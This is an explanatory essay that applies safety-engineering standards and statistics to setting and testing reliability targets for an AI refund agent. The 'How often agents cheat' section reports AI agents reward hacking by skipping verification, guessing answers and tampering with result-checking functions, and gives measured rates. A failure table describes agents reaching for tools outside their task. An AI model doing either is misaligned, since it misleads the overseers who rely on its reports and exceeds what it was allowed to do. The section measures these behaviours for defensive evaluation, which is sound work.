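Many engineers build the list using failure mode and effects analysis. They go through the system part by part, asking how and why each part could fail, how anyone would notice, and what would limit the damage. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI systems and include failures that no single part causes. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. None of these three steps seems to be a failure on its own. A refund agent could issue a wrong refund in the same way if its files still include last year's policy.

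Suppose a large retailer with a million refund requests a year wants to use the agent. Its list of failures might include an undeserved refund of £20, an undeserved refund of £2,000, a refusal to pay a customer who is owed money, and a message that reveals a customer's risk flag. Each needs its own target, because a good average can hide a few very bad errors. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score for this reason. Pan and colleagues offer a single figure for risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They also note that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so the average depends heavily on cases that may never turn up in a test.

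The retailer then decides how often it can tolerate each hazard. Say it accepts one serious wrongful payout a year, where "serious" means over £100. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces the formula in IEC 61508 for a safeguard that acts on demand:

target failure probability = tolerable hazard rate / demand rate

With one serious payout a year and a million requests a year, the target is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million requests.

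A usable requirement states what the safeguard must do and how reliably it must do it. The IEC, the international body that publishes the standard, gives the example of a valve on a pressure vessel that must open in 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar and reduce the risk 150-fold (IEC, 2022). The retailer could require that no refund over £100 goes out unless the order and the refund policy support it, with at most one exception per million requests.

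For hazards without usable numbers, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) includes qualitative methods, such as a matrix that grades events by severity. The right method depends on the industry and the circumstances.

### The main grading schemes

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the ranges:

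| Level | Probability of failing when called on | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The on-demand column is for systems that have to act no more than about once a year. The refund agent works all day, so the hourly column is the fairer comparison. A vendor who advertised the agent as "better than SIL 4" because its target is 10⁻⁶ per request would be using the wrong column. In the hourly column, one serious payout a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which is 11 times the maximum even for SIL 1.

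Carmakers use ISO 26262, which has four automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to D. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (up to 4), and how hard it is for the driver to avoid harm (up to 3). The standard assigns levels using a table, but adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A potentially fatal fault in everyday driving scores 3 for severity and 4 for frequency. If fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, it scores another 3 and is rated ASIL D. For random hardware faults, ASIL D has a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

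Aviation regulators classify each failure condition by the worst effect it could have on the aircraft. That severity determines both the probability they allow for the condition and the level of the software involved under DO-178C, the airborne software standard.

| Worst effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
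| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

American and European guidance both explain where the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided by 100 to get 10⁻⁹ for each.

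### What a grade means for software

The failure targets in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, as the software company itemis explains in its glossary, so a SIL 3 rating doesn't mean that software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. For faults in software or in the specification, each SIL instead sets requirements for how developers work. The levels in DO-178C also set such requirements, and meeting them doesn't yield a failure rate. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in each decision can change the outcome on its own.

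According to IEC, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, and the safety integrity level (SIL) scheme arose because faults in design and specification were becoming more important. In a study it cites of 34 incidents involving control systems, faults in the specification were the main cause of 44%, and changes made after the system entered service were the main cause of another 20%. Replacing worn parts sooner would have prevented very few of these incidents.

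There is decent evidence that rigour works. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, failed to meet its requirements. But several accidents happened when software met its requirements. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway. Its software was required to hold back the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs registered weight, which delayed braking.

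A vendor's claim that a product is "SIL 2" is some evidence of how carefully people built it, but it reveals little about how often its software fails. IEC also stresses that a SIL applies to a safety function, not a product, so a certified valve controller doesn't make the whole chain from sensor to valve SIL 2. HSE likewise wants engineers to confirm that the complete function reaches its level, even when its parts are certified.

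### Learned components

Even as guides to rigour, the older standards fit machine learning badly. DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to requirements and to test all of it. A neural network consists of a small amount of code that multiplies and adds, and millions or billions of learned numbers. A single input can run nearly all of the code, so a tester could quickly reach full coverage and still know almost nothing about the network. Nobody can trace an individual learned number back to a requirement.

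ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs extra methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and nobody has yet identified methods that would be enough for class III. A general-purpose language model seems very unlikely to belong in class I. The report only gives guidance, but ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, TS 22440, that sets requirements.

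For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 to AI components and covers matters such as the quality of training data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition came out in 2023, requires the developer to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It also requires measurements in service that would show if the argument were wrong. It doesn't set a pass mark, so the developer has to propose and defend one.

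The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more autonomous ones. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

In the meantime, engineers can often avoid giving the learned component a demanding grade. ISO 26262 lets them split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. Both parts can meet ASIL B, or one can meet ASIL D while the other needs only ordinary quality management. Similarly, the retailer can put the strict requirement on a small payment program, which people can test thoroughly or even prove correct, and a looser one on the language model.

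### Dividing the retailer's target

Suppose the retailer plans three layers for refunds over £100. The language model wrongly approves a serious payout for 1 in 1,000 requests. An automatic check then misses 1 in 100 of these wrongful payouts, and a member of staff misses 1 in 10 of those that get past the check.

The figure for staff comes from HSE, which assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over training, instructions and alarms, one in 100 may be achievable. An operator who fails one time in ten is a weak safeguard by the standards of safety engineering. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls equipment "sub-SIL" if it reduces a risk by a factor of ten or less.

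If the layers fail independently, the retailer can multiply:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

Out of a million requests, the model makes 1,000 serious errors, the check lets 10 of them through, and staff let one of those through, so the plan meets the target exactly.

Now suppose a tenth of the model's 1,000 errors always get past the check, perhaps because the model and the check both misread the same clause about sale items. The check also misses 1% of the other 900 errors, which adds 9 to those 100. So 109 wrongful payouts reach the staff, who miss a tenth of them, and about 11 go out each year.

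More generally, if the check never catches a share *b* of the model's errors, the expected number of serious payouts a year is:

1,000 × (*b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.01) × staff miss rate

| Share of errors the check never catches | Payouts a year if staff miss 1 in 10 | Payouts a year if staff miss 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 100 | 10 |

An overlap of 1% doubles the number of mistaken payouts. Improving the check in other ways helps only up to a point, because even if it caught every error outside the overlap, 100 would still reach the staff and 10 would be paid out.

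Ordinary testing can easily miss the overlap. If the vendor measured the check on errors that testers had planted, such as refunds for the wrong order, it could truthfully report that the check misses 1 in 100. But the same check would miss 109 in 1,000 of the errors the model itself makes, so the vendor has to measure the check on those.

The figure for staff may also be too optimistic. An operator who responds to an alarm knows that something is probably wrong. But if 50,000 refunds a year exceed £100 and 10 wrongful ones get past the automatic check, only about one in 5,000 of the refunds a reviewer sees is wrongful. Someone who has approved thousands of good refunds in a row may not look closely at the next one, especially if the screen shows that it passed the automatic check.

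### Programs and models that fail together

A common-cause failure is one in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. A standard way to estimate its effect is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. Two components that each fail once in 1,000 demands should fail together once in a million demands if they are independent, but about once in 10,000 if the beta factor is 10%.

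HSE recommends keeping safeguards independent by using physical separation, different technology and different manufacturers, and by examining anything they share, such as a power supply or a maintenance crew. The retailer's layers could share the order database, the policy document and the employee who updates both. If the database lists a delivered parcel as lost, the model, the check and the reviewer will probably all approve the refund.

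Redundancy was once a popular way to handle software faults too. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the output. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows that the calculated reliability of such a system depends heavily on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, two should fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If two actually fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are over 300 times more frequent than calculated, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably not include one.

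In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

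Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people made mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson didn't think that ambiguity in the specification caused any of the shared faults.

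Voting may still be useful. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1997 analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, who found that a vote among three programs was five to nine times more reliable than one program on average. That is far less than the improvement we would expect if the programs failed independently, but it could be worth paying for.

AI has made the extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the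 average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Most of the benefit came from outvoting the worst programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. But more than half of the programs never failed, so carefully selecting one program might have worked as well as voting.

The overlap can be much larger when AI models do the work themselves. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Some of this could come from the second agent inheriting the first one's mistakes, but giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap. Using a model from a different vendor made no further difference. A retailer that uses a second copy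 of the refund model to check the first should therefore expect their failures to overlap a good deal.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

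Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong, possibly because strong models get the easy questions right and miss only those that mislead other models too. The retailer's overlap *b* could then rise even as the total number of errors falls.

The evidence is mixed. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models extract official hazard statements from web pages about nine chemicals. One model never failed in 90 runs, another failed in 7 of 87, and a small one failed in 30 of 90. A majority vote among them failed once. That was slightly better than predicted by assuming the models fail independently, though nine chemicals are too few to settle much. The vote was also no better than the best model alone. Tunctürk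 and colleagues point out that the step that combines the answers can fail too. If it failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model.

Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components are independent. If four agents in a chain each succeed 75% of the time, the whole chain might never succeed, because each agent could fail on a different quarter of the tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range of possible success rates by measuring how often agents succeed or fail on the same tasks. In one four-agent chain, adding four such measurements to the ten they already had raised the guaranteed minimum success rate from 25% to 41%.

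For the retailer, the cheapest improvement is probably a check that works differently from the model. An ordinary program that compares each payout with the price of the order doesn't read the clause about sale items, so it won't misread it. But the program can't catch a wrongful refund that matches the price, so the retailer still has to measure how many errors get past both the model and the program.

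### Who decides what is tolerable

All of these calculations start from one serious payout a year, and no standard supplies that number. According to Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change*, IEC 61508 doesn't specify how much integrity a particular application needs. IEC defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, so somebody still has to decide how much risk those values allow.

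*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the limit of tolerable risk from work at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It considers a risk of 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable. Between these figures, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

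A retailer can reasonably choose its own limit for wrongful payouts, because it loses the money. It is less suited to setting limits for wrongful refusals, which save it money at customers' expense, or for leaks of customers' data, which also harm customers. Those limits should come at least partly from outside the company, and the law supplies part of them.

One reason to set stricter targets as AI systems become more autonomous is that removing human checks lets more failures through. If the retailer removes the staff who approve large refunds, wrongful payouts rise about tenfold, from 11 a year to 109. ISO 26262 is also stricter when no driver can intervene. A potentially fatal fault in everyday driving is rated ASIL B if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, but ASIL D if nobody is at the wheel. Speed is another reason, since an agent that misreads a new policy can repeat the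 error hundreds of times before anyone checks.

This is a reason to require more reliability from the remaining parts, but not necessarily to lower the limit on harm, since one serious payout a year is equally tolerable with or without staff. If the retailer's human staff used to approve 50 wrongful payouts a year without help, an agent that makes 11 is an improvement, even though it misses the target. The limit should change when the agent gains new powers, such as closing accounts or reporting customers for fraud, because it can then make worse errors than an undeserved refund.

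## Testing whether an AI system meets its target

The retailer now has a target for each hazard and needs tests that could show whether the agent misses any of those targets. Vendors usually quote an average score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. That average doesn't show whether the agent would succeed if given the same task again, or how much harm its failures cause.

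### Why average accuracy isn't reliability

Suppose two refund agents each complete 90% of a benchmark's tasks. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of success on every task. The other is steady, always completing the same 90% of the tasks and always failing the rest.

If the vendor runs each task five times, the erratic agent has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of getting all five attempts right, while the steady agent does so on 90% of the tasks. Researchers call this all-or-nothing score pass^5. Many benchmarks instead report pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds. On pass@5, the erratic agent scores 99.999% and the steady agent 90%. This measure suits a programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep the best one, but not a customer asking for a refund, who gets only one answer.

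Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with a score called outcome consistency. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The erratic agent scores 0.8², or 0.64, and the steady agent scores 1.

An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Using a small number of runs also inflates the score, because several lucky successes in a row look like consistency. With five runs per task, the erratic agent's score would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

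### Twelve measurements of an agent

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measurements that Rabanser and colleagues propose, grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Measurement | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does the same request get the same decision every time? |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Does the agent use the same kinds of action on each run? |
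| Consistency | Order of actions | Does it take them in the same order? |
| Consistency | Resources | Do its cost and running time stay steady? |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools time out or return errors? |
| Robustness | Environment | How much remains when dates or field names change format? |
| Robustness | Wording | How much remains when customers phrase a request differently? |
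| Predictability | Calibration | When the agent is 80% confident, does it succeed 80% of the time? |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Is it more confident when it succeeds than when it fails? |
| Predictability | Brier score | How large is the average squared gap between confidence and result? |
| Safety | Compliance | In what share of tasks does it break no rules? |
| Safety | Harm severity | When it does break a rule, how bad is the result? |

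A well-calibrated agent can still have poor discrimination, meaning that its confidence doesn't separate its correct answers from its mistakes. Suppose an agent that is right 90% of the time reports 90% confidence in every case. It is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer can't use its confidence to choose which cases to send to staff. The Brier score, scaled here so that 1 is best, combines calibration and discrimination. This agent would still score 0.91, so a high Brier score doesn't show that an agent can identify its own mistakes.

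Rabanser and colleagues published their results in February 2026 and later presented them at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing, files and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

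Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers turned off each model's deliberate randomness where possible, so that any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also gave the agents five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task, and a language model checked for broken rules.

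Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the newest ones broke far fewer rules, but outcome consistency hardly improved. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

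Most models handled failing tools and altered data formats well, but many were still sensitive to paraphrasing. This is surprising because rewording a request seems like a smaller disturbance than breaking a tool. The most common rule violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, so the retailer has chosen one of the harder jobs for an agent.

The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and the model that judged rule violations can make mistakes. With randomness turned down, the agents may have looked more consistent than they would in normal use. Faulty answer keys in τ-bench are another limit, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Nearly all the agents looked better calibrated on the 26 tasks with sound answer keys than on the full set of 50.

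### Sixteen right answers to an easy question

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies an all-or-nothing score to questions that people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those at the front aren't steaming. The exam has 544 text and image questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variations on its wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

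The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly and passed 92.4% of the families. The weakest of the 18 passed 18.6% of the families.

If Astra's errors were independent, it would get all sixteen attempts right in only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families, and it behaves more like the steady agent than the erratic one. The retailer can make some use of this, because 73% of the models' wrong answers were failures of visual perception. An agent that reads only text would avoid most of these errors, but one that judges customers' photos of damaged goods wouldn't.

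Kelly and colleagues kept an original question in the exam only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The questions are therefore harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions, so the exam doesn't measure how often a model gets easy questions wrong in ordinary use. It also consists of single questions answered without tools, so it doesn't test what an agent does over a long task. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so 16 right answers in a row would be a demanding standard for people too.

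### How often agents cheat

An agent can also get a good score without doing the work, by exploiting a weakness in how the task is scored. This is called reward hacking. If the retailer judged its agent by the number of cases it closed, the agent might close some without answering the customer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, guessing the answer from nearby data, and tampering with the functions that check the result.

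Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December with 17 public benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, and several other models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates of 10% or more.

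These rates measure how often agents cheat when they have an opportunity. To predict how often its own agent would cheat, the retailer also needs to know how often it would have one. If one in 100 of the retailer's million yearly requests gave the agent an opportunity, a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 cases of cheating a year, and 4.1% would mean 410. Gray Swan recommends a rate "very close to 0%" because agents encounter these opportunities many times a day. The rates don't cover honest mistakes, so a model that never cheats could still misread the refund policy.

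Counts of cheating can also be too low because some cases go undetected. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions, then checked the model against examples people had identified. Because the model could still miss some cases, AISI treats its results as lower bounds. NIST gives a similar warning about its own figures, even though people had confirmed every case of successful cheating it reported.

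### From failure modes to tests

The retailer can't get its own failure rate from a public benchmark, so it needs a test plan. A failure mode and effects analysis is a good place to start, because each failure on the list suggests a test to run and a warning sign to look for. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels. A component can give a wrong output, an agent can skip a check or retry endlessly, its actions can exceed its authority, or a group of agents can lose information between them. They also list typical causes, signals and controls for each kind of failure, which the retailer could adapt:

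| Failure mode | Possible cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | The refund policy changes | Errors rise on a fixed set of reference cases | Retest and send doubtful cases to staff |
| Brittleness | The agent relies on particular wording | Accuracy drops when testers rephrase requests | Use fixed data formats and a simple fallback |
| Overconfidence | Training rewarded confident answers | The agent makes errors at high stated confidence | Let the agent abstain |
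| Stale memory | The agent keeps old notes indefinitely | Outdated facts reappear in new cases | Set expiry dates and check for contradictions |
| Unsafe action | The agent has more access than it needs | It tries to use tools outside the task | Limit its access and require separate approval |

Most of the tests should use requests that resemble real ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes this in its definition of reliability, which is the chance of completing n tasks drawn independently from the actual pattern of use. This definition no longer applies when one task affects the next, as it can with an agent that has a memory. The retailer should therefore count a whole conversation as one trial and include long conversations and returning customers in the tests.

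A random sample would contain few of the requests that matter most. If 50,000 of the million yearly refunds exceed £100, a sample of 10,000 would include only about 500 of these. The retailer could instead test 5,000 small refunds and 5,000 large ones, then weight the results by each group's share of all refunds. Suppose the agent gets 10 small refunds wrong (0.2%) and 50 large ones (1%). Its expected failure rate in service is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 1%, or 0.24%. The unweighted rate of 0.6% would be much too high.

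Repeating a task cannot replace testing new ones. An agent that passed all 165 GAIA tasks five times would have 825 successes. If these counted as separate trials, the trial-count formula would support a claim of at most one failure in 275. But the steady agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, so its 825 successes count as only 165 trials and support a claim of at most one failure in 55. The retailer therefore needs to test thousands of different requests and repeat a smaller sample of them to measure consistency.

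Statistical methods may eventually reduce the number of tests needed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) presents a way to estimate very low error rates with fewer runs. Its experiments used fairly small models on maths problems generated from templates, which are much more uniform than customers' complaints.

### Faults and stress

Some failures happen only when something else has already gone wrong. If the order database times out once in 1,000 requests, 1,000 ordinary test conversations would include about one timeout. Testers can instead force timeouts in a fifth of the conversations, which gives them about 200 to examine. A good agent retries or explains that it can't look up the order, but a bad one might treat the error as proof that the order doesn't exist and refuse the refund.

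The retailer can then use the result to estimate how often the agent will fail in real use. If the agent mishandles 5% of timeouts, and real timeouts affect one request in 1,000, they should cause about 50 failures per million requests. This estimate assumes that the artificial faults resemble real ones. A database may go down for an hour and affect every customer at once, so the testers should simulate a long outage as well as scattered timeouts.

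Engineers also test machines under unusually harsh conditions so that weaknesses show up sooner. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this: running more tasks than usual, supplying harder or corrupted inputs, and making the surroundings worse. The retailer could replay the tasks from the week before Christmas in one afternoon, or leave an old refund policy among the agent's files. These tests show where the agent breaks, but the retailer can't use them to estimate a failure rate unless it knows how common each condition is in service. Resistance to hostile inputs needs separate tests because attackers choose their own conditions.

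The tests should use the complete product. Pan and colleagues cite experiments that deliberately introduced faults and showed that an agent's reliability depended on the software around it as well as on its model. A vendor's results for a model alone therefore don't show how the retailer's agent will handle a timeout.

### Severity and retesting

Each failure also needs a severity rating. Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average weight. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. The retailer probably wouldn't consider these agents equally safe. A wrongful payout of £2,000 costs 100 times as much as one of £20, but the highest weight is only four times the lowest.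 The retailer already has a target for each kind of failure, so it should count each kind separately.

Each retest after a change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the refund policy has to include enough conversations to catch a problem. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the retailer needs about 2,300 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Running the same requests through both versions usually reduces that number, because some of the variation between requests cancels out. Rerunning a fixed set of past failures after every change also helps, since an update can bring back an old fault.

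### Counting failures in service

Pre-launch tests can't include everything that customers will do, so the retailer has to keep counting failures after launch. Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS, for this. Staff record each failure, find its cause and fix it, then check whether the failure rate has fallen. Pan and colleagues propose a version for AI, in which a fix might be retraining the model, rewriting a policy or removing a permission.

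Each record should include the severity of the failure, the version of the system, the information and tools the agent used, and what staff did about it. The retailer also needs to log how much the agent is used, including all the requests that went well. Public collections of AI incidents rarely include this information, so they are useful for learning how agents fail but can't show how often. The retailer should also track how long staff take to notice a failure, and what share of unsafe actions its controls block before those actions affect anything outside the system.

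Customers rarely report a refund that is too large, so staff could audit a random sample of closed cases every week to estimate how many failures went unreported.

Failures also tend to come in clusters. If they were independent, a retailer that expected 12 wrong refunds a month would normally see between about 5 and 19. But if the system misread one clause about sale items, it could issue 40 in an afternoon. Statisticians call such counts overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than counts of independent events would. If the retailer ignores this, it may mistake a few months with few errors for an improvement.

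Pan and colleagues use Californian records of driverless test cars leaving autonomous mode to show how much this can matter. The records cover 479 of these events, known as disengagements, at Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. For each company, the researchers estimated how fast the monthly rate of disengagements per mile was changing.

Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the data don't show that Waymo improved. The 95% range for the trend runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%. Because the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would have, the researchers multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it from 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points. Without this adjustment, the fall would have looked like weak evidence of progress.

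Two other companies still showed improvement after the same correction. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, even though Pony AI's counts varied three times as much as independent events would. Zoox showed no clear trend, but it had driven relatively few miles.

The correction allows for the clusters but doesn't identify their cause, which could be changes in routes or in the fleet. Disengagements also aren't crashes, and counting them misses any dangerous behaviour that didn't lead to a takeover. The retailer would have the same problem if it counted only cases where staff overruled the agent.

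### Evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars now provide some of the best field evidence on any AI system. In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The figure follows from the trial-count formula and the American average at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

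By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost RAND's distance, which applies only if nobody dies. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Injuries are more common, so they provide evidence much sooner. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives Waymo's figures of 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, compared with 2.34 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 183 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate. Clustering is very unlikely to explain the gap. Even if Waymo's crashes varied as much as Pony AI's disengagements did, the upper end of the 95% range would be about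 230.

The comparison with human drivers is a bigger source of doubt. Waymo calculated the human figure itself and added an estimate for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Clubic puts this correction at 32%. Without it, human drivers would still have more than three times as many injury crashes as Waymo's cars. The comparison leaves out motorways, covers cities with almost no snow, and doesn't allow for the time of day. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. They think much of the difference could come from automatic emergency braking.

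An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reached similar results with older data. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes that people would normally report to the police was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

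The overall rate averages over large differences between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, although the sample there was small. A company planning to use the cars in a new city can't assume it will get the average result.

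The IIHS also had to use the same definition of a failure for driverless cars and human drivers. Driverless car companies must report minor contacts that ordinary drivers would ignore. The researchers judged that people would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes they reviewed. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage though companies don't have to. The retailer might also count failures inconsistently if it logs every slip by the agent but records staff errors only when someone complains.

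Waymo's total also goes back to 2019, so it must combine many versions of the software. The total is good evidence about the company's record, but weaker evidence about a recent update.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

Rabanser and colleagues argue that these separate measurements are needed because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so accuracy alone can't distinguish an erratic agent from a steady one. They accept that a model that never made a mistake would also be perfectly consistent and could safely report full confidence every time, which is why some people expect reliability to follow from capability.

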